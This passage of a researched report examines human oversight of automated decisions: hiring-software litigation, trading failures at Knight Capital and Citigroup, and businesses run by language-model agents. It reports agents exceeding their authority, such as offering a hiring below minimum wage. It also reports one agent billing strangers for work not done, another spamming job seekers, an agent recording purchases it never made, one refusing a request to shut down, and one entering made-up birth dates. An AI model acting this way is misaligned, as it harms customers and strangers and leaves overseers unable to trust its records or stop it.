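The pymetrics study doesn't show what employers did with the software's recommendations, which is its main gap. The researchers think employers very probably rejected applicants the software didn't recommend, and the number of applications makes that plausible. But the researchers couldn't see how often a manager looked at those applicants anyway.

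### Mobley v. Workday

In an American lawsuit, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*. He sued Workday, the software vendor, rather than the employers. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let him go ahead with the argument that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

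In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 Workday failed to get the claims under California law dismissed. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the court ruled that having its headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for those claims.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group. It also asked the judge to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider groups based on race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could include millions of people. Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny. The company says that two companies built the three disputed tools, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to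 configure them, and that no evidence shows its AI scored the people who joined.

On 9 March 2027, a judge will hear Workday's request to break up the group of applicants suing it for age discrimination, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. If the judge grants the request, those applicants would have to sue one by one. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

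Workday may be right that its customers formally made the decisions, because they chose the settings and could hire anyone. But if a recruiter sorted 1,000 applications by Workday's score and read only the top 50, the score determined the outcome for most of the others. The score may have had little effect if she read all 1,000. The same tool could therefore have been advice at one employer and an automatic rejection at another, which supports Workday's argument that the applicants' cases are too different to try together.

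To belong to the group claiming age discrimination, an applicant has to show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. This is hard to prove because applicants rarely learn from a rejection email whether a knock-out question, a ranking or a recruiter was responsible. The best evidence would be the employers' records of whether anyone opened the application before rejecting it.

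## Automated trading and the power to stop it

Trading software may send more orders in a second than a trader could read in an hour. Trading firms therefore set limits before trading starts and give someone the power to stop the software if those limits fail.

### From a decision to a trade

Suppose a fund manager, or a model that predicts share prices, decides that a fund should sell 100,000 shares in a company. Offering all the shares at once would push the price down, so the fund gives the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into smaller orders. Traders call the original order the parent and the smaller ones its children. A common type of algorithm aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of the day's trades with larger trades counting for more. If 12% of a day's trading usually happens in the first half hour, the algorithm tries to sell 12,000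 shares in that time, perhaps through 60 orders of 200.

Each child order then goes through automatic checks. One may reject an order priced too far from the market, while another totals the orders the firm has sent and blocks more once the total passes a limit. A router then picks an exchange, whose computers match the order with the buyer offering the highest price, or with the earliest if several offer the same price.

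One morning in August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second. Checking each trade as it happened, at five seconds per trade, would have taken about 7,400 people.

People can still watch totals and use a kill switch. What the firm loses before the switch takes effect is roughly

loss = r × (n + d + s)

where r is the loss per minute, n the minutes it takes to notice the problem, d the minutes to decide what to do, and s the minutes to do it. At Knight, r was about $10 million. An automatic limit cuts all three delays to almost nothing, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought of beforehand.

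### How much trading is automated

Professional trading without computer algorithms is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. ESMA thinks firms trading with their own money are especially likely to use algorithms. These are the regulator's judgements, not counts, and the briefing doesn't give separate percentages for shares, bonds or currencies.

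Any percentage would depend heavily on the definition of algorithmic trading. EU law counts trading as algorithmic if software sets any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. It excludes software that only picks the exchange, or that only suggests an investment which a person then trades by hand. A fund manager who chooses every share herself but sells through a VWAP algorithm is doing algorithmic trading. The low share of British financial firms that expect AI agents to execute trades doesn't contradict ESMA, because an execution algorithm doesn't have to use AI.

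ESMA rejects some firms' argument that their trading isn't algorithmic because a trader has to authorise the orders. It reasons that the software has still determined part of the order. For example, a trader who approves 60 child orders with one click hasn't chosen their sizes or times.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that turned parent orders into child orders. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work.

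The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. When marked orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each order.

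Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly identify the source of the position. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit was $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If the positions grew at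 a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second.

Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. It was understandable to suspect the new code on its first day of use, but removing it activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Someone at Knight could presumably have disconnected the router much sooner, but the firm had no procedure for halting it when it malfunctioned, and its engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Stopping it would also have left customers' orders unfilled. Suppose a ten-minute stop would have cost $1 million, while a real fault would have cost $10 million a minute, or $100 million over the same ten minutes. Stopping the router would then have been worthwhile even if staff thought there was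 only a 2% chance that it was faulty. An engineer who hasn't done this calculation in advance, and who would have to explain a needless stop to her boss, will probably look for the cause before stopping the system.

Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It had a warning ten months earlier, when one desk accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC says the firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

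### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup's London business ten years later, the software did flag a mistake, but a person dismissed the warnings. On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

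The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down and the software had used −1 as the unit price. The total field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. Reading them all would have required scrolling through about 40 screens. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first without scrolling through the list. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing feed its warning showed only that the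 total could not be found. A final box did show the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders in the basket:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

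The hard blocks cancelled the largest orders and let the others continue because they checked each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, so 349 orders of $1.9 billion each, or about $660 billion in total, could have passed the value check. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block until Citigroup added one 11 days after the error.

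Monitoring staff didn't catch the mistake either. The team that normally watched these orders had staff on leave and had handed the monitoring to another desk eight minutes before the sale began. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders but didn't escalate them. When the market fell, the desk called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed its concerns 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

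The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, in a separate system that measured the desk's risk. Cancelling took several attempts and succeeded at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within the first five minutes of selling, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The loss could have been much larger if the VWAP algorithm hadn't been set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. When the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. Firms often choose fast software because it saves money, but here the slow pace of selling gave a person time to notice the problem.

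The trader made a serious mistake, but the warnings made a second one likely because, as the Prudential Regulation Authority observed, traders could easily click through them. Suppose a desk sees such a warning 200 times a year and the order is fine 199 times. A trader who always overrides the warning is right 99.5% of the time. But if each correct override saves $1,000 of delay and the wrong one loses $48 million, the overrides lose an average of about $239,000 each. The share of overrides that help was a reasonable guide for the winter coats, but it is nearly useless when one wrong override can lose far more than the correct ones save.

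Citigroup had also loosened an automated check that suspended trading in a share if the price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The check suspended only eight orders that day. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

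### The flash crash of 2010

Limits inside one firm can't prevent trouble caused by several firms' algorithms reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, puts much of the emphasis on one large sale. A fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tracking the S&P 500 share index. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

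Under that rule, the algorithm sold more when trading volume rose, even if no lasting buyers had arrived. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, began trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. If such trading lifts the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the algorithm's target rises from 900 to 2,700, although nobody wants to hold more contracts than before. The fund company finished selling in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, had taken more than five hours.

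At 2:45:28 pm the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover shortly after trading resumed. No manager at the fund company or the high-frequency firms had to recognise the problem first. As with pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, a manager who looked only at her own firm's software might have found that it was doing what she had asked.

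Automatic pauses made things worse in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had software that stopped trading when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to stop, but so many stopped at once that some shares traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The Chicago pause stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas a firm's own kill switch may remove one of the last willing buyers while others keep selling.

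Inquiry into the causes continued after the 2010 report, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, safeguards introduced after 2010 proved inadequate in August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds seemed to diverge from the value of their holdings.

### Changing the model at Two Sigma

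Someone who changes a trading model can redirect thousands of orders without overriding any of them. In January 2025 the SEC announced that the investment firm Two Sigma would pay $90 million in penalties over weaknesses in how it protected its models. According to the SEC, employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019, but the firm didn't fix them until August 2023. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings.

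The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 the employee, Jian Wu, secretly changed at least 14 models he had helped create. The models were supposed to forecast securities' performance independently, but his changes made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. He allegedly earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. Prosecutors charged him separately the same day as the SEC.

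Because the firm combines many models, a copied forecast gets too much weight. If ten models count equally and one is secretly changed to copy another, the copied forecast has a weight of 20% instead of 10%. The firm then buys more of some shares than it intended, but each order may look normal, so limits on price and size would probably not block it. The SEC alleges that the changes cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

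For 21 months, Two Sigma's managers kept the formal right to approve its models, but if the allegations are correct, one employee had more real authority than they did over some of the firm's trades. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have helped only if the software blocked unapproved changes.

### What the rules require

Knight and Citigroup both broke rules that were already in force. The SEC adopted the American one, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have a clearly wrong price or size, or seem to be duplicates. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each order, and it doesn't mention a kill switch.

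Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without saying that its controls did comply, and the chief executive hadn't noticed the difference. The staff who first assessed the controls had mainly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. They hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

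The EU's technical standard, RTS 6, is more detailed, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The standard requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. A check like that might have stopped Power Peg. Firms also need a kill switch that can cancel all their unexecuted orders, and live monitoring that produces alerts within five seconds.

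RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its checks have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. If Citigroup had handled its soft warnings this way, someone who hadn't typed the order would have looked at the basket before the sale began.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in how firms oversaw those checks. Some firms hadn't clearly assigned responsibility for them, some compliance staff didn't understand well how they worked, and firms with bought-in algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests. The FCA required formal attestations from two of the ten firms to make sure they improved, according to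 its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

ESMA reports similar results from its 2024 review with national regulators, which followed the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. Most firms had built in pre-trade checks, but the way they ran them varied and wasn't always robust. In its 2026 guidance, which isn't binding, ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It expects a firm to be able to suspend a bought-in algorithm without the supplier's consent. Amazon's warehouse managers had less power over their own company's staffing software, since they had to ask a product manager to switch it off.

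The FCA based its review on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. These may miss gaps like the one the Prudential Regulation Authority found at Citigroup, which had tested each of its systems separately but not how an order would travel through all of them. But enforcement cases cover only failures, and nobody publishes a count of the mistaken orders that hard blocks stop, so it is hard to say how well the rules work overall.

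### Applying these controls to slower decisions

A shop could copy some of these controls quite cheaply. If it caps each discount at 50% and a faulty forecast puts 3,000 products on sale at 49% off, every price passes the check, the way many of Citigroup's orders did. A limit on the average discount would stop the whole batch. The check should also use different data from the pricing software, so that one broken feed can't both cause a wrong price and let it pass.

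A kill switch is harder to copy outside trading. A trading firm that cancels its orders can usually stay out of the market for a while, although it may be left with risks it meant to offset. But a warehouse manager who switches off the staffing software during a shift still has to decide where people work. She needs a recent plan to fall back on, or enough practice to make one herself, and the firm has to arrange this before the software fails.

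Speed doesn't usually rule out human review of business decisions that take hours or days. No number of staff could sensibly review 1,480 trades a second, but a firm that makes five job offers a month can have someone read each finalist's application properly. If a pricing manager has 3,000 prices to approve by noon, the firm can move the deadline or hire another manager. It may decide that neither is worth the money and drop the review, but the review was still possible.

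Preset limits are also best at catching errors that are obviously too large, like a basket more than 7,600 times its intended size. Screening software that keeps rejecting good applicants who took time off to look after children may never break such a limit. It also shows no growing loss on anyone's screen, so nobody knows when to press a kill switch.

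## Business tasks run by language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a goal in ordinary words, plans how to reach it, and then acts step by step, for example by searching a database or paying an invoice. If a firm gives it the tools, it can also email a supplier, sign a contract or offer someone a job, whereas a pricing system can only choose a price, good or bad. The firm doesn't have to list in advance which decisions the agent will make, so the same agent may only advise on one matter while acting alone on another.

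### Reordering coffee beans

A café might give an agent access to its stock records, email and bank card, and tell it to keep coffee beans in stock for less than €1,500 a month.

| What the agent does | What a person could do | Can the café undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from past sales that the café needs 60 kg a month | Correct the estimate | Yes, at no cost |
| Emails three suppliers for quotes | Approve the list and the wording | No, but a request for a quote commits it to nothing |
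| Offers a six-month commitment in return for €18 a kilo | Limit the terms it may offer, or take over the conversation | Partly, since the supplier now knows what the café would accept |
| Accepts the contract | Approve or refuse it | Only if the supplier or the contract allows it |
| Pays €1,080 for the first month | Approve or refuse the payment | Perhaps, through a refund |
| Updates the stock records | Correct them | Yes |

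Firms often control such purchases with an approval threshold, a limit above which an agent or employee needs a person's sign-off. Rijo (2026), in *Approval threshold*, gives the example of an advertising agent with a $20,000 limit that has to pause before a $25,000 purchase. If the café sets a threshold of €1,500 per payment, the monthly payments of €1,080 don't need approval, although the contract commits the café to €6,480 in total. Even if a manager approved every payment, she would see the first one only after the agent had accepted the contract, so she needs to approve the total commitment beforehand.

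In a larger firm, one person usually chooses the supplier, another approves the spending and a third pays, so each can catch the others' mistakes. An agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can combine these jobs under one identity, removing the separation between them, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026). The firm can avoid this by not giving the agent all three jobs.

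### Claude's office shop

The AI company Anthropic left payments to people when its Claude model ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. The software developer Willison's post *Project Vend* quotes Claude's instructions from the first phase in 2025, which were to generate profits and not to order much more than about 30 of each product. The shop lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

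Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of a project in which Claude ran a business, this time with newer models. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, but it had no way to pay, so every purchase had to go through a person. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks.

Anthropic believes that stricter procedures were among the most useful changes. Claude now had to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Claude could also see at all times what it had paid for its stock, and could collect money from customers before ordering. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so it can't say how much each change contributed.

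Adding other agents had mixed results. One made custom T-shirts and other merchandise and earned a decent profit on many of its products, which Anthropic attributes partly to its having a clearly separate job. Another acted as chief executive and had to approve all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full value of the sale.

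The chief executive agent refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper agent and had many of the same blind spots. A firm that adds a second agent as a check may therefore get much less protection than it would from a second person or a fixed rule.

The human check on purchases also didn't cover the agents' promises. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The deal was worth only $260, so most spending limits would have allowed it. The shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In both cases, an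 employee noticed the mistake in the conversation and stepped in.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agents. The reporters got the shopkeeper agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

### Agents with budgets and staff

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since given agents control of larger businesses. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, where an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. The shop had a budget of $100,000. According to *On Running a Real Business*, an account written in Luna's name, the agent ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules without prior approval from a person. A model's description of its own independence is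 weak evidence, but this one fits what Andon Labs has said about the shop.

The company kept more control over dismissals. In August 2026 Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it first had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna had issued repeated warnings before recommending dismissal, and that people reviewed and carried out the decision. Luna was therefore closer to an advisory system for dismissals, while its stock orders could take effect without approval. The worker's record makes this an easy case, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers would reject a less convincing recommendation.

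Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers itself and guarantees their pay, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

Mona, another Andon Labs agent, negotiated supplier contracts, hired staff and bought stock for a café in Stockholm, and business boomed, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of them running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

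Newer models haven't solved this problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
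| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent little on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. The businesses ran for just over three days, which is very little time for a new firm to make a profit, so the test is better evidence of how the models behaved than of whether they could eventually succeed.

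An earlier version of Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending business with about $15,500 on average, the highest balance on the leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Agents seem to have more trouble finding real customers than simulated ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave those two models and four others some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

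Established companies are using agents for business decisions too, but they seem to publish little about the limits they set. Agents already negotiate with suppliers and close deals, but companies still have to work out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media, which buys advertising for clients, said on a recent panel that people should be involved in every task. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, asks whether the software enforces such rules. An agent may misread an instruction to spend no more than $20,000, but it can't overspend if the account holds only that much.

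### How users delegate as they gain experience

The best data on how people supervise agents come mainly from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

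Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one message. Anthropic attributes the difference to people switching from checking each step to watching for trouble.

Some of the difference in automatic approval may arise because heavy users were more willing to trust the agent from the start. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February 2026 averaged about five sessions a day.

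As users gain experience, their interruptions of the agent may not increase as fast as the amount of work it does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each message led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed in the same way, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. This comparison is rough because an expert at a task can be new to the tool.

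The same study found that users made about 70% of decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of decisions about how to do it. This division often makes sense in programming, where people can test the result before they release it. It is riskier in the café, where the owner decides to change suppliers but the agent decides how to get a good price, including whether to accept the six-month commitment.

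Anthropic's autonomy study also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. That figure is an upper bound, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. However, customers may have reviewed some of the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

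Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. The findings therefore mostly describe people who write software, not managers who hand over a firm's decisions. A purchasing manager can't run a test to find out what is wrong with a bad contract, so she may take longer than a programmer to learn when to step in.

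### When there are too many actions to approve

A manager with an hour a day for approvals can spend two minutes on each of 30 requests. If an agent sends her 600, she has six seconds for each, which isn't long enough to read a supplier's contract.

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. A high approval rate, like a low count of overrides, could mean that users have stopped checking or that most requests were fine. A firm could find out which by slipping in a few bad requests.

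The coding-tool company Cursor has moved much of the checking of its agent's actions to another AI model. Fixed rules cover many actions, and the model reviews those that need judgement. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something safer. The system interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how many bad actions the system misses.

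A firm could instead require its manager's approval only for actions it can't undo. Anthropic classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, about five of the 600 requests would need approval, and the manager could spend 12 minutes on each. A purchasing agent would probably have a higher share, since it often writes to outsiders and makes commitments. Even at 10%, the manager would have a minute for each of 60 requests, compared with six seconds each if she reviewed all 600.

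Approving actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect, as Citigroup's limits on single orders did. A monthly spending limit, or a cap on the stock of any one product, would stop ten reasonable candle orders from adding up to far too many candles.

Spending limits don't prevent agents from causing harm without spending money. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the startup Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents a computer and $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they spent only about $360 of the combined $2,100 on outside transactions, but one agent billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The $300 limits also didn't apply to the cost of running the models, which was around $2,800. The instruction encouraged aggressive behaviour, so a firm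 that sets a more careful goal might see less of it. The firm would still need limits on whom an agent can contact and bill.

Logs help people work out what happened, provided that the agent doesn't write them. Before a conference in June 2026, staff at Fortune sent dozens of requests to an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. A manager who relied on Vendo's notes would have thought the items had been bought, but the card statement would have shown no payment for them. A staff member also asked Vendo to shut itself down and return control to a person, and it refused. The refusal may have been right, since a stranger shouldn't be able to switch off a firm's purchasing, but a kill switch has to work without the agent's agreement.

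Google has developed a payment system for agents that records what information each party saw, which can help settle disputes. According to the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), this doesn't help when an agent buys something its owner didn't approve. In that case, the owner needs to be able to cancel the purchase.

Firms can make more actions reversible by adding a delay. The café's agent could prepare its orders by noon and send them at five unless the manager stops them, which would give her an afternoon to notice a six-month contract. The café would occasionally miss a good price by waiting, and the delay helps only if she reviews the orders. Some actions can't be undone, so they need to be checked in advance. Bottleneck Labs could void the invoices its agents issued, but it couldn't recall the 2,797 spam emails they sent.

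## Whether managers understand the systems they supervise

If the café's agent waits before sending its orders, the manager has time to stop a bad one, but she still has to recognise it as bad. How much she needs to know about the agent depends on why she might overrule it.

### Four things a manager might know

Suppose pricing software recommends 30% off a winter coat, and the manager has just heard that a cold spell is coming.

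| What she might know | In this case | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| What the software aims at | The highest revenue this week | She can refuse a discount that would hurt the brand |
| Which data it uses | Sales and stock, but no weather forecasts | She can act on the cold spell without counting it twice |
| Why it produced this result | 400 coats left and slow sales | She can spot a wrong input, such as a bad stock count |
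| When it tends to fail | In a product's first month | She can decide which prices to check |

A manager who knows that cold weather is coming, and is considering a smaller discount than the software has set, mainly needs to know whether the software already has the forecast. If it does, reducing the discount would count the cold twice. She doesn't need to know how the software weighs stock against sales. So the 27% of managers who told the OECD that they couldn't follow their software's logic may still be able to make some useful overrides.

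Someone with 3,000 prices to approve gains most from knowing when the software fails, but this is also the hardest thing to learn. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) studied demand forecasts for about 1,888 products sold by a large Chinese online retailer. People improved the forecasts most when they looked far ahead and demand was fairly predictable. People helped least with short-term forecasts of uncertain demand, which is where a manager might feel most need to step in. The study compared similar products, so unmeasured differences between them could explain part of the result. At the car-parts firm described in FM magazine, managers' judgement did help with volatile products, so a firm probably has to use its own records to find out where its managers improve on the software.

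### Why better software can weaken the check

Learning where software fails takes effort, and good software gives a manager less reason to make that effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, built this into Aghion and Tirole's model of authority. In their version, a firm decides whether its software or its manager has the final say. The software finds the firm's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. The manager has to make an effort to learn what the options are worth, and she succeeds with probability e. She also prefers a slightly different option from the firm's.

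If the software has the final say, her work matters only when the software finds nothing. With an effort cost of e²/2, and her own favourite option worth 1 to her, she chooses e = 1 − E. The firm's average payoff is then

E·B + (1 − E)²·α·B

where B is the value of the firm's best option and α is the fraction of B that the firm gets from the manager's favourite. If she has the final say instead, she uses her own favourite when she finds it and the software's choice when she doesn't.

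Suppose, for example, that B is €100, α is 0.9, and the manager values the firm's best option half as much as her own favourite.

| How often the software finds the best option | Payoff if the software has the final say | Payoff if the manager has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Never | €90 | €90 |
| 50% | €72.50 | €80 |
| 80% | €83.60 | €86 |
| 95% | €95.20 | €92.40 |

In the 50% row, software with the final say earns the firm €50 on average. The manager finds something in only half of the remaining cases, which adds €22.50. The firm would have done better without software. Giving the manager the final say makes her work harder, because the firm then uses whatever she finds. The firm does best by letting the software decide only when the software is very good.

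A firm might therefore choose weaker software on purpose. Athey and colleagues describe a case for "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the manager dislikes so much that she works to avoid them.

The example generously assumes that the manager finds a good option every time she works alone. If she cared half as much about the result and found a good option only half the time, improving the software would always raise the payoff when the software had the final say. The model also leaves out the value to the firm of the hours she saves. The example is a reason to watch what happens to managers' effort after an upgrade, but only weak grounds for refusing one.

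### Recruiters with good and bad software

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken a maths test in an OECD survey, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision.

Each recruiter was randomly assigned one of three kinds of software or none, and those with software knew how accurate it was. The recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications, and the results come from the other 32.

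| Software | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

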